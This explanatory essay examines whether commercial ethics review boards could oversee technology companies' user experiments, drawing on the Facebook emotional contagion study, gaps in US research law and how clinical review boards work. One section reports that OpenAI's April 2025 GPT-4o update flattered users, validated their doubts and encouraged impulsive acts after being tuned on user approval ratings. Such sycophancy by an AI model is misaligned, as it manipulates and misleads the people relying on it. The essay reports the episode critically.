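# Commercial ethics review boards and the oversight of technology companies' user experiments

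## User experiments and the gap in research law

Companies that run websites and apps often test changes through user experiments, which engineers call A/B tests. The company gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares what they do. Large technology companies run thousands of these experiments a year, and US law mostly does not require anyone outside the company to review them first. By contrast, before a hospital or drug company tries a new drug on people, an institutional review board (IRB) normally has to approve the study. An IRB is a committee that reviews studies on human beings before they start and can require changes or refuse approval. Many IRBs belong to universities and hospitals. Others are commercial IRBs, for-profit boards that the sponsor or researcher pays to review a study, and they already do much of the ethics review in drug research.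 Technology companies could perhaps hire such boards to review their user experiments, as drug companies do for their trials.

Most user experiments test minor changes. Upworthy, a US media site, wrote several headlines for the same story, randomly chose which one each visitor saw and counted the clicks. Because the choice was random, a difference in clicks too large to be luck had to come from the headline. *The Upworthy Research Archive*, a dataset that academics later assembled from the site's records, holds 32,487 of these experiments. Few people would want a committee to review each one. But the same method can also test changes that matter much more to users, and the law does not treat those experiments differently.

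IRBs exist because researchers abused people. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, deceived them about their illness and withheld penicillin long after it had become the standard treatment. The press exposed the study in 1972, and two years later Congress passed the National Research Act. *Why Can't We Be Friends?* (Schroeder 2016) recounts that the Act set up a national commission, whose Belmont Report set out the principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Federal agencies then wrote those principles into the Common Rule (45 CFR 46, subpart A), which governs research with human subjects that federal agencies conduct or fund. Under it, an IRB must identify a study's risks, see that the researchers reduce them, weigh the remaining risks against the expected benefits, and check that participants will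 give informed consent unless the conditions for waiving it are met.

### The Facebook emotional contagion study

The case that brought user experiments to public attention began as a routine product test. From January 11 to 18, 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the ranked stream of friends' posts. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), one of them a Facebook data scientist and the other two from Cornell University, published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They wanted to know whether emotions spread between people who never meet face to face, and Facebook wanted to know whether emotional posts keep users engaged.

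Software classified a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a standard list of positive words, and as negative if it contained one from a negative list, so no researcher read the posts. In one group, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out each time the user loaded the feed, with the exact chance set by the user's ID number. In a second group, the same was done with negative posts. Each group had its own control group, which lost a similar share of posts at random. The controls had to be separate because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and only 22.4% contained negative ones, so removing a tenth of the positive posts took about twice as much out of the feed. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' own pages, and Facebook did not filter direct messages. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted something that week,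 so roughly 310,000 of the people whose words the researchers analyzed had emotional posts filtered out of their feeds.

The effects were very small. When people saw fewer positive posts in their feeds, the share of positive words in their own updates fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these changes amounts to about one word per thousand. The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. Users who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words than their controls.

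The small size of the effects may not be reassuring. Kramer and colleagues argued that small effects matter at Facebook's scale, and calculated that even the smallest would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. An average over 155,000 people also hides any effect on the few who were already distressed. Elizabeth Buchanan, a research ethicist quoted in *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* (2014), raised the case of a user on the verge of a breakdown who saw a week of mostly negative posts. Miguel Roig, a psychologist, called that risk remote but real, and noted that a teenager's feed could have been among those altered. Eric Meslin, who directed a bioethics center, thought the outrage was overdone. This debate took place after the study. Nobody independent had asked Facebook about the risks beforehand, when the answer could have changed the design,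 for instance by excluding minors or telling people afterwards.

Users had not meaningfully agreed to the experiment. The researchers wrote that everyone accepts Facebook's Data Use Policy when they open an account and that this amounted to informed consent. But according to Schroeder, Facebook added the word "research" to its terms only four months after the experiment.

Two of the three authors worked at a university with its own IRB, but that board did not review the study. The law professor James Grimmelmann compared the participants' statements in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), on his blog The Laboratorium, and they do not fit together well. Cornell stated that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Professor Hancock had seen only results, never data, so its IRB concluded that he was not directly engaged in human research and that no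 review was required. Cornell described its researchers' part as initial discussions, analysis of the results and work on the paper, but the paper's list of contributions credits all three authors with designing the research. Susan Fiske, the psychologist who edited the paper for PNAS, understood from the authors that the Cornell board had approved the study as a "pre-existing dataset", when it had actually found that no approval was needed. She decided that the journal should not second-guess the board.

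The public reaction surprised the researchers. One received hundreds of worried emails, according to *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019). The Laboratorium's dated list of what followed includes press reports of inquiries by privacy regulators in Britain, Ireland and Canada, a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, and a letter to the FTC from Senator Mark Warner. Kramer apologized for the way the paper had described the research and for the anxiety it caused. In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote in an *Editorial Expression of Concern* that Facebook's data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and the chance to opt out, but that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. The journal did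 not retract the paper. In October Facebook announced a new internal review process for its research.

*Emotional Contagion*, a section of the sociologist Matthew Salganik's *Bit by Bit*, reduces the outcry over Facebook's experiment to two complaints, that users had not consented beyond accepting the terms of service and that no third party had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics. A hired board might address the second complaint, but it could address the first only if its standards required fuller consent.

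On July 28, 2014, while the argument over Facebook's experiment continued, the dating site OkCupid disclosed that it had experimented on its users too. It had told some pairs whom its formula rated as poor matches that they were excellent ones, and it found that people sent more messages when they believed they were compatible.

### Why no one had to review it

The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, provided that the agency has formally adopted the rule, according to HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). Universities come under it because they take federal grants, and the statute behind it requires institutions that apply for health research grants to have an IRB. Facebook received no federal research funding, as Relias Media's *Special Report* on the affair explained. The words "otherwise regulates" also do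 little to bring platforms under the rule. The FTC, the agency most involved in how platforms treat consumers, is not among the sixteen departments and agencies that Meyer's *There Oughta Be a Law* (2020) lists as having signed the revised rule by October 2019.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules, which apply to private companies regardless of who funds the work. This is why drug makers need IRBs. But the rules cover only research on regulated products, which do not include news feeds. According to Marshall University's guidance for researchers, the FDA defines research as an experiment on people that involves a "test article", such as a drug or medical device.

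The Common Rule is also limited by its definition of research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Upworthy wanted to know which headline would win on one story, and that is hard to call generalizable knowledge. Much A/B testing would therefore fall outside the Common Rule even if a federal agency paid for it. The Facebook study, by contrast, was designed to establish something about human emotion and was published in a scientific journal. It also changed what people saw, and the Common Rule counts manipulating someone's environment for research purposes as an intervention. The study fell outside the Common Rule because it had no federal funding, but it would have been human subjects research on any ordinary reading if the same three people had run it on a federal grant.

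The legal definition of research depends on an experiment's purpose, which is a poor guide to its risk. A company can run the same experiment on its users' moods twice, once to write a paper and once to raise the time they spend on the site. Users would experience both the same way, but only the first looks like research in the legal sense. The definition also gives companies some reason to keep their findings private, since publishing makes a test look more like research and draws critics. Meslin similarly warned in 2014 that going after Facebook could drive such work underground.

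Collaboration with a university does not necessarily close the gap. Under federal guidance, the review requirement depends on whether an institution is "engaged" in the research, and an institution whose staff receive only de-identified results may not be. Meyer cites the Cornell–Facebook arrangement as an example. Cornell's IRB reached a similar conclusion about the Upworthy archive, because it contained no information about individuals and Upworthy had run the tests years earlier without the academics. That seems right for tests of headlines. But when academics help to plan an experiment, the same reasoning lets the company run the part that affects people without any required review.

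When federal officials revised the Common Rule, they considered extending it to more research. In 2011 they asked for comments on requiring institutions with some federal funding to apply the rule to all their human research. By 2015 they had narrowed the proposal to clinical trials that the FDA did not regulate, at US institutions that already received federal support for human subjects research. The draft's definition of a clinical trial included experiments on "behavioral health-related outcomes", which might have covered a study of mood. A slim majority of the roughly 70 comments opposed the proposal. Universities objected that it would add paperwork without much more protection, and others feared that it would cover student projects and low-risk quality checks.

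The Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), which sets out and explains the final rule, dropped the extension. Even the full proposal would not have covered Facebook, because it still depended on the institution taking federal research money. Several commenters said that the real gap was at institutions with no federal funding, and that Congress would have to fill it. The agencies acknowledged that they lacked the statutory authority to apply the rule to all human research in the country. They also decided to end the option for institutions to pledge formally to the government that they would follow the Common Rule in all their studies, though institutions may still follow it in all their studies as their own policy.

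The agencies had also proposed to declare certain quality-improvement and program-improvement work "not research", but HHS lists both ideas among those it did not adopt. Whether an A/B test counts as improving a service or studying the people who use it therefore remains a matter of judgment, usually that of whoever is running the test.

There is a reasonable case for leaving things as they are. *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* describes two decades of debate over wider coverage. President Clinton and a federal advisory committee on radiation experiments favored it, but the prevailing view was that covering everything would be cumbersome and hard to enforce when most of the studies in question carry little risk. That is a good reason not to send 32,487 headline tests to a committee, but it has little bearing on the small number of experiments that try to change how people feel. States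 may also go further than the Common Rule, as Maryland has.

### Testing chatbots on their users

In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update turned out to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts. The rollout finished on April 25, and the company began to reverse it on April 28. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A few days later, the company explained in unusual detail what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

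Before a launch, OpenAI runs automated evaluations and safety checks, has its own experts talk to the model, and A/B tests the new version with a small number of users. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and how much they use the product. For this update, the A/B test results looked good, but some of the expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. Management went with the A/B test and launched the update, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

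The test was unlikely to catch the problem. Among other changes, the update added a training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. OpenAI then judged the result partly by whether users liked it, and people tend to like flattery. OpenAI conceded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show the fault and that it had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

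None of this needed outside approval. The A/B test served a launch decision, so it would be hard to call it research under the Common Rule, and drug trial rules don't apply because a general-purpose chatbot is not a drug. A review board might have found the gap in the testing, since a competent reviewer would ask what harm a change might do and how the test would detect it. But some OpenAI staff had already come close to identifying the gap, and the decision-makers overruled them. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over such concerns even when the A/B results look good, and to use volunteers for some early testing. Both promises are sensible, but they are self-imposed.

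The stakes of user experiments have, if anything, risen. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study which found that some users of AI companions respond with grief when an update changes the companion's personality. The study was not a company's experiment on its own customers, but it suggests that testing a new personality on some users is rather different from testing a new headline.

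### What a hired board would have to provide

A technology company could easily hire a commercial ethics board to review its user experiments even where the law does not require it, since these boards already sell their services. Whether this would be real oversight depends on four things.

1. A real power to refuse. The board must be able to stop an experiment or insist on changes, and the company must not be able to overrule it or quietly take the study elsewhere. Advice that managers can set aside is what OpenAI's testers gave.
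2. Sound standards. The board needs criteria that separate a headline test from an attempt to shift people's moods, and that settle when users must be asked or told. Rules written for drug trials may not do this.
3. Sight of the relevant experiments. A board can only judge what reaches it. If the company decides which tests count as research and sends over only those, the worrying ones may never arrive.
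4. Answerability to someone other than the client. Some outside party, such as a regulator, a court or the public, has to be able to find out how the board decides and do something about it when it decides badly. Otherwise the only people in a position to complain about a lax board are the ones paying its fees.

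## How commercial review boards work in clinical research

Drug companies have hired outside ethics boards for decades, so clinical trials are the best place to see what a technology company would get by doing the same. Suppose a drug company wants to test a new migraine pill on 600 people at 40 clinics. Some of the clinics belong to university hospitals, and the rest are private practices that also run trials. The company, which regulators call the sponsor, applies to the FDA for permission to test the drug on people and may go ahead after 30 days unless the agency objects. But no clinic can enroll a patient until an IRB has approved the trial.

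### Choosing and paying the board

The sponsor usually chooses the board because the FDA doesn't specify which one must approve a trial. Private practices rarely have their own board, so they use the commercial one the sponsor has hired. University hospitals have their own and may insist on using it. If they don't, they sign a reliance agreement, a contract to accept the outside board's review that also sets out each side's responsibilities. The Government Accountability Office describes these arrangements in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023).

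The sponsor also pays the board, which normally charges for the first review of the trial plan, then for each clinic that joins, each later change to the plan and each yearly renewal. The board earns the first fee whether or not it approves the trial, but it earns the later fees only if it approves. In a trial with 40 clinics, those later fees can total far more than the first. Researchers with federal money can also hire commercial boards. In 2016 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) clarified that institutions could use their federal funding to pay an outside board that reviews a study for all its sites.

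### From submission to approval

The doctors who run the trial at the clinics, called investigators, send the board the protocol (the full plan of the trial) and the consent form that patients will sign. The board's staff check the file and decide how much review the study needs. Low-risk studies can get expedited review, in which one experienced member reads the file and may approve it alone. To qualify, a study must fit one of the categories that federal regulators have published and pose no more than minimal risk, meaning harm or discomfort no greater than people meet in daily life or in a routine examination. Only the full board can reject a study.

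A trial of a new drug goes to the full board. Federal rules require the board to have at least five members of varied backgrounds, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the organization that runs the board. The board can approve a trial only if a majority of its members, including a non-scientist, are present and a majority of those present vote in favor. The unaffiliated member may be absent for the vote.

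Board members may not take part in reviewing a study in which they have a conflicting interest, except to answer the board's questions, but some do. Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed members of academic boards for a 2015 article that GAO cites. Among the members who reported conflicts, 25% had voted on a study in which they had one, and 20% did not always disclose them. The survey did not cover commercial boards.

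The rule also covers only individual members. Neither the Common Rule nor the FDA's regulations require a board to manage the conflicts of the company that owns it, such as the company's interest in keeping a client. Commercial boards take some precautions that federal rules don't require. Five of the six independent boards that GAO interviewed bar the company's business staff from serving as members, and some forbid members to own shares in the company or restrict what they can learn about its finances.

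The board must weigh a trial's risks, check the consent process, and determine that the clinics will recruit patients fairly. In a trial of a migraine pill, for example, it might ask for an extra blood test or a consent form that describes a side effect more frankly. The sponsor then revises the documents and sends them back to the board.

A commercial board can hold a drug company to these demands because the law requires a board's approval. A clinic that enrolled patients without it would break FDA rules, and the sponsor would endanger its chances of selling the drug. A technology company that hired the same board to review a change to its news feed would face neither consequence, and the board would have only the powers the company gave it by contract.

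### Turnaround times

Speed is a major selling point of commercial boards. Four of the independent boards in GAO's sample took about a week from submission to first review, while three boards attached to universities, hospitals or other institutions took between three and eight weeks. Two independent boards reported reaching final approval in about three weeks, compared with about 18 weeks for two of the institutional boards.

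These figures come from a handful of boards themselves, and 18 weeks is probably not typical. Sandra Berry and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, studied 263 government, hospital and university boards in 2017 and 2018. Studies that needed full-board review took an average of 25 days at government boards and 44 days at university boards, so the gap between university and independent boards is more likely to be several weeks than several months. RAND gave no average for independent boards.

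The people GAO interviewed attributed the gap in turnaround times mostly to staffing. Commercial boards meet weekly or more often, pay their members and employ staff to process the files, while university boards rely largely on unpaid faculty members and doctors with other jobs. But university boards also tend to look for ways to improve a study's design, and many universities send the protocol to a separate scientific committee. Some of the extra weeks may therefore go to scrutiny that a commercial board leaves out, though turnaround times alone don't show how much.

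### After approval

After approving the migraine trial, the full board must review it again at least once a year while it runs. The 2017 revision of the Common Rule dropped this yearly check for most studies that went through expedited review, though the FDA still requires it for the studies it regulates. If the sponsor wants to raise the dose four months in, it needs the board's approval first, unless patients are in immediate danger. Investigators must report unanticipated problems that put patients at risk. The board can suspend or end its approval if patients suffer unexpected serious harm or a clinic ignores the board's requirements.

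Most of this depends on what the sponsor and the investigators choose to tell the board. Ten of the eleven boards in GAO's sample said they would visit a clinic, or have their institution do so, after a complaint. Only two of the six independent boards also made routine visits, compared with four of the five attached boards. Two of the independent boards that made no routine visits told GAO they expected sponsors to monitor the clinics and report any violations. FDA regulations require the sponsor of a drug trial to monitor its progress. No such regulation would apply to a platform running its own experiment, where it would be both sponsor and investigator.

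### How two firms came to dominate the business

The first independent review board opened in 1968, but the FDA gave the business its main push in 1981. Until then the agency had required IRB review mainly for research at institutions. Its new regulations extended the requirement to trials elsewhere, including those in private doctors' offices, and those doctors had no board to turn to. During the 1980s industry trials grew faster than federal research funding, and around 1989 drug companies' spending on clinical trials overtook the entire NIH budget. Trials that would once have taken place in university hospitals were increasingly run in private clinics, and their sponsors wanted quick answers.

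Federal agencies later encouraged multisite trials to use a single board. The FDA recommended this in guidance in 2006. Universities worried that they would be liable for another board's mistakes. Around 2009 and 2010, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the Common Rule in research supported by its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), made clear that they would not be. In 2018, NIH began to expect single-board review for the multisite studies it funds, and in 2020 the revised Common Rule made it compulsory for most federally supported multisite studies. Any board can fill the role, but commercial boards have more practice at it and more staff.

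As the boards became profitable, private equity firms began to buy them. Such firms typically combine several small companies into a large one and sell it at a profit. Western IRB, one of the oldest boards, merged with Copernicus Group in 2012 to form WCG, which then bought four more boards. Chesapeake and Schulman Associates bought six other boards between them before merging to form Advarra in 2017, and Advarra has since bought three more. At least 17 formerly separate boards now belong to WCG or Advarra.

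GAO's interviewees disagreed about whether private equity investment in review boards was good for participants. One expert thought the money had paid for well-trained staff who produced trustworthy reviews, and two boards without such backing agreed that it had made the field more professional. Most of the experts also worried that pressure for profit and speed had made the boards less attentive to possible harms. A conflict of interest can also arise when an investor in a board has a stake in companies whose research the board reviews. Novo Holdings, for example, has invested in WCG and controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk.

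GAO counted review boards using an HHS registry, which boards must join before they review research that HHS supports or the FDA regulates. In April 2021 the registry held 2,303 active US boards, run by 1,780 organizations. Universities had 56% of the boards, and independent boards made up only 2%. GAO measured how much work each kind of board did using an FDA database of experimental drug trials, in which investigators name the board that approved their study. Independent boards reviewed 25% of this research in 2012, 41% in 2020 and 48% in 2021, when they overtook the universities for the first time. WCG and Advarra accounted for about 92% of the independent boards' share in 2021, or roughly 44% of all the drug research in the database that year.

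The figures are imperfect because investigators submit forms to the database voluntarily, the database leaves out medical devices, and GAO's category of independent boards includes nonprofit ones. FDA officials also said that the pandemic had shut down much university research in 2020 and 2021, which may have inflated the commercial share. The pandemic cannot explain the whole rise, though, because the share had been growing for years before it. The FDA's own assessment in 2024 also found that independent boards review about half of the clinical research it regulates. A technology company looking for a commercial board would mostly choose between two firms, both of which built their business on drug trials.

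### The FDA's single-board proposal

Drug trials without federal money still don't have to use a single board. In September 2022 the FDA proposed *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022), which would require US institutions taking part in the same FDA-regulated study to rely on one board, with some exceptions. The agency at one point expected to finish the rule in January 2026, according to WCG's *Demystifying FDA Processes*, but had not done so by August 2026. In June 2026, HHS published *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan for speeding up early drug research, which says the FDA is "considering rulemaking" on the subject, even though the agency had already proposed a rule. In August the law firm Mintz, in *FDA Flux* (2026), still described the FDA as considering whether to require a single board, and predicted that academic medical centers might resist handing over their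 reviews.

HHS wants the change because separate reviews of the same document slow trials down. In its plan, it estimates that IRB approval, contract negotiations and other steps can delay the first patient's enrollment by up to 13 months. It also argues that duplicate reviews don't benefit participants, but this is open to doubt. A dozen boards reading one protocol will repeat a lot of work, but each might notice something the others missed. GAO's interviewees thought it unclear how single-board review would affect participants.

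The rule would also determine who chooses the board. In federally supported research, the funding agency names the single board or accepts one proposed by the lead institution, under the eCFR's *Cooperative Research* provisions. In drug trials, WCG expects sponsors to choose, and clinics that dislike the choice would have to stay out of the study. WCG is not a neutral commentator, since it would probably gain business from the rule. But if it is right, the sponsor, which wants the study approved, would pick the only board that reviews it.

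### Federal inspection

The FDA and OHRP both inspect review boards, but OHRP's inspections are broader. An FDA inspector visits, reads the board's procedures and up to a year of minutes, and examines up to three studies. OHRP sends a team of eight to ten people, who examine 30 to 50 studies, attend one or two meetings, and review the institution's whole system for protecting participants.

OHRP's inspections are much more thorough, but they are rare. It completed 88 in fiscal years 2010 to 2021, two-thirds of them after complaints or other signs of trouble. It aims for three or four routine inspections a year, among more than 2,000 boards. The FDA completed 1,599 inspections over the same period, about 133 a year, although the pandemic cut the number to 52 in 2020 and 20 in 2021.

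Federal regulators gave commercial boards less attention than their share of the research would suggest. OHRP officials told GAO that their authority over independent boards had been unclear until 2018. OHRP completed its first routine inspection of an independent board in 2022 and found violations. In a 2024 assessment, the FDA found that independent boards, which oversaw about half of the research, made up less than 5% of the boards it had selected for inspection.

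Inspectors mostly find problems with paperwork. The FDA's warning letters most often cited poor minutes and missing written procedures. Only 4% of FDA inspections led to the most serious finding, which calls for official action, though the rate for independent boards was 7%. OHRP found violations in 42% of its inspections, but the two agencies' rates are not really comparable because the FDA puts lesser faults in a separate category that requires no enforcement. From 2010 to 2021, the agencies' findings led to restrictions on just eight boards, all imposed by the FDA.

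Inspections do occasionally examine the substance of a board's decision. Between 2004 and 2009, doctors at 22 US sites gave premature babies either higher or lower levels of oxygen, both within the accepted range, to see which would better prevent an eye disease that can cause blindness. More babies died in the lower-oxygen group. In 2011, after the trial had ended, OHRP began to investigate the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham. Two years later it concluded that the university's board had approved consent forms that failed to mention reasonably foreseeable risks, including a higher risk of death. OHRP then put its enforcement on hold while it wrote guidance on what counts as a foreseeable risk, and it was still finalizing the guidance in January 2023.

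The agencies also don't know much about the boards they oversee. In an undercover test that GAO reported in 2009, OHRP registered a fictitious commercial board. OHRP has since posted notices that registration is not evidence of competence. Both agencies use the registry's counts of studies when deciding which boards to inspect, but the counts contain large errors. One organization with eight boards entered their combined total for each board, so its studies were counted eight times.

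Each agency inspects boards only for research that comes under its own rules, so a technology company's experiments would fall outside even this limited oversight. Neither agency would normally have reason to look at how WCG or Advarra had reviewed a test of a chatbot's personality.

### Accreditation

Boards can also seek accreditation from the Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs (AAHRPP), the only active accreditor in the United States. An applicant first checks its own policies against the association's standards, which draw on the Common Rule and the FDA's regulations. People from similar organizations then visit, read the policies and interview the staff to see whether the staff understand them. The first round costs about $13,000 to $91,000, depending on how many studies the board oversees, and annual fees are about $6,000 to $28,000.

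About 200 US organizations hold this accreditation, including all the major independent boards. Several people told GAO that it was the hallmark of quality, and boards said that it had helped them find gaps in their procedures. But the visitors do not audit meetings or decisions or talk to research participants, and officials at OHRP and the FDA told GAO that there was no evidence that accreditation improves a board's quality. Because WCG and Advarra are both accredited, accreditation could not help a technology company choose between them or help the company's users judge its choice.

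### Why nobody knows whether boards protect people

Nine of the eleven boards in GAO's sample collect data on their own performance, mostly on how many studies they review, how long reviews take, how satisfied their customers are and whether they follow the regulations. A commercial board could do well on all of these measures while approving studies it should have stopped. Three boards track participants' complaints, violations by investigators or unexpected problems, and one surveys participants about their experience.

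Measuring protection directly is hard. If the migraine trial ends and no patient has come to serious harm, the result alone doesn't show whether the drug was safe, the doctors were careful, or the board was right to insist on that extra blood test. If a patient does come to harm, the board may still have made a sensible decision with what it knew. The sponsor, the investigators and the FDA are also meant to protect the patient, so it is difficult to separate out the board's part. Commercial boards also usually lack contact details for the people in the studies they oversee, so they cannot easily ask them anything.

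An assessor could get around this problem by sending several boards the same mock protocol, containing a serious flaw, and seeing which of them caught it. GAO suggested this option, along with audits of meetings by other boards and surveys of participants. It had in effect already run a small version of the test in its 2009 undercover investigation, when it sent a plan for a fictitious medical device to three commercial boards. One board approved the plan and later closed. Three boards are too few to show how common such failures are, but the investigation shows that someone could measure them.

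### What has happened since the GAO study

GAO made four recommendations in January 2023, and HHS agreed with them. The GAO page that tracks them was last updated with information from December 2025.

| Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|
| OHRP should make the study counts in its registry accurate | Partly addressed; a revised form awaits approval by OHRP's leadership |
| OHRP should assess each year whether it inspects enough boards | Open; OHRP is developing a new way to select boards |
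| The FDA should make the same yearly assessment | Partly addressed; GAO expects to close it after reviewing the FDA's written procedures |
| OHRP and the FDA should consult others on how to measure boards' effectiveness, and adopt measures as appropriate | Closed as implemented |

The most useful change is the FDA's decision to inspect independent boards at least every five years and set no fixed timetable for the others. The agency calculated that inspecting every board once in five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times what it can manage. Focusing on independent boards is a sensible use of limited staff, since a failure at WCG or Advarra would affect far more trials than one at a small hospital. OHRP has made less progress, and blames staff cuts for some of the delay.

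GAO's recommendation on effectiveness is closed because HHS consulted experts as requested, but nobody has adopted a new measure. In October 2023, a federal panel, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), sent OHRP recommendations for using existing standards and inspections, developing new tools and funding research into which methods work. Experts discussed four possible approaches at a public meeting in October 2024.

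HHS terminated its research ethics advisory committee, SACHRP, effective March 31, 2025, according to the department's *SACHRP Committee* page. The committee's expert volunteers had advised the government since 2003. The lawyers Bourque and Hesse (2025) noted in *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research* that its recent subjects had included the use of artificial intelligence. HHS has therefore lost a source of advice on the kind of research that technology companies do. The advocacy group Public Citizen considers federal oversight of research ethics to be "under serious threat".

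HHS may also exempt more kinds of low-risk research from review, through a possible revision of the Common Rule included in its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*. Supporters want to spare researchers and boards needless work, and exempting a headline test would be reasonable. But if Congress ever brought platforms under the Common Rule, companies could try to fit many of their experiments into the new exemptions.

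## The case for hiring commercial boards

Federal oversight of commercial boards is weak, but a platform that hired one would otherwise have no outside review. Suppose a company wants to test whether a warmer chatbot personality keeps people talking longer. If an employee reviews the plan, the executives who want the result can overrule any objection, and they can also affect the employee's career. They don't have that power over members of a commercial board. OpenAI's managers could overrule the testers who had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o, but they could not so easily have overruled an outside board with a contractual right to refuse.

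A commercial board could also gain experience that a single company lacks. A chatbot company might test a new personality two or three times a year. A board that worked for several such companies would review many test plans, and its members would learn what the plans tend to leave out, such as a way to notice when some users have become dependent on the product.

A practical argument for commercial boards is that they already exist. WCG and Advarra have paid members, staff, written procedures, federal registration and standard contracts, so a platform could send them a study next month without waiting for Congress to set anything up. They would also answer in days or weeks, which matters to companies that change their products constantly.

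### Letting university researchers choose a board

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has argued at some length for outside boards, though for academic research and not for platforms. Universities usually steer researchers to their own IRBs. Federal rules allow any compliant board to review a study if the university signs a reliance agreement, but many of the researchers IFP interviewed did not know that outside boards were an option. IFP wants federally funded researchers to have a right to choose one.

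IFP traces the problems with university boards to the late 1990s. Nicole Wan died in 1996 after receiving a lethal dose of an anesthetic in a study at the University of Rochester, and Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in 1999. From 1998 to 2002, HHS halted or limited federally funded studies at eight leading research institutions, including Duke and Johns Hopkins. Its inspectors looked largely at whether boards had documented every step, so universities hired compliance staff to do this. IFP, drawing on the sociologist Sarah Babb, argues that the boards came to protect the university's grants more than the people in its studies.

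University review can delay a study for years. In one of IFP's cases, a research team wanted to study a rare disease using samples that a biobank already held, so nobody would have undergone any new procedure. Approval took two and a half years. The university made the team work through a staff writer, who took six months to write a first draft, and the application then went through rounds of contradictory edits. IFP later described the plan, without names, to an accredited independent board, which thought the study would almost certainly count as exempt. That board would have charged a one-time fee of $1,105 and answered in about a week.

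IFP also thinks outside boards are less likely to defer to powerful people, and its main example is Gelsinger's death. James Wilson, who led the trial, directed a major research institute at the university and held a large financial interest in a biotechnology company that stood to benefit. The university depended on the company for research funding, had given it exclusive licenses and had waived parts of its own conflict-of-interest policy. Most members of the committees that oversaw the trial were university faculty. Investigators later found that the researchers had departed from the trial plan and failed to report patients' bad reactions properly, and that nobody had corrected them. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, in defending for-profit review, has also pointed to universities' own conflicts of interest.

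Under IFP's plan, a university would have to accept any properly constituted and registered board that a researcher picked. It could refuse to host the study only on narrow grounds, such as a lack of suitable facilities. If it thought the board had approved something unethical, it could complain to federal regulators, and the study would stop while they considered the complaint. Universities would also have to stop paying for their own boards out of the overhead they charge on grants, a practice that makes in-house boards look free. Each grant would instead have a budget line for ethics review, and researchers could compare what different boards charge.

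Boards might compete for this business by being lenient. IFP replies that all boards must follow the same federal rules, that a failed audit would threaten a board's ability to operate, and that drug companies already send much of their research to independent boards. It also says nobody has shown university boards to be ethically superior. That is fair, but nobody has shown the opposite either, and the threat of an audit is fairly weak when federal findings led to restrictions on only eight boards in twelve years. To strengthen that threat, IFP proposes inspecting the big independent boards more often and perhaps limiting researchers' choice to accredited ones. This fits poorly with its claim that the plan needs no new enforcement body, since OHRP would need considerably more staff.

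IFP has better evidence on delay than on protection, but even its evidence on delay is patchy. Its main comparison is between one veterans' hospital's review times from 2009 to 2011 and the times that one independent board, BRANY, publishes about itself. IFP treats the hospital as typical based on informal conversations with academics. It also cites a review of 52 earlier studies, which found that boards often reached different judgments on identical protocols. This is a reasonable argument for sending similar studies to the same board, although a board could also be consistent by approving everything.

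### Applying the argument to platforms

The argument for these boards is somewhat weaker for platforms than for university researchers. University researchers must get approval from some board, so IFP's plan would change only which one reviews them. A platform can choose to have no review at all, and it could drop one that was going badly unless it had committed itself in advance.

IFP's answer to the concern about leniency also depends on federal rules and audits, which would not cover a board's work for a platform. A university that distrusts an outside board can complain to regulators, but nobody inside or outside a technology company would have an equivalent place to complain. The board's concern for its reputation may still provide some check, because WCG and Advarra make their money from drug trials, and a scandal over a chatbot experiment could worry clients who need a board that regulators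 trust.

The claim that commercial boards are experienced is also more of a prediction when applied to platforms. These boards have reviewed thousands of drug protocols but probably very few changes to a news feed. They would gain that experience only if platforms sent them a steady supply of studies, and they would have the least experience when reviewing the early ones.

Of the advantages that commercial boards offer universities, the separation between reviewers and management applies best to technology companies. A company's staff may hesitate to stop a team whose product brings in revenue, just as a faculty committee may hesitate to stop a star researcher who brings in grants. An outside board removes that pressure in both cases, though the company would still choose the board and pay its fees.

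Instead of using WCG or Advarra, several technology companies could found a board together, as four New York medical centers did in 1998. The centers had decided that their own boards were too slow to attract industry trials, so they set up a shared one, BRANY. Members of the new board could specialize in user experiments from the start. But the board would have no income from reviewing drug trials, so it would depend entirely on the companies it reviewed.

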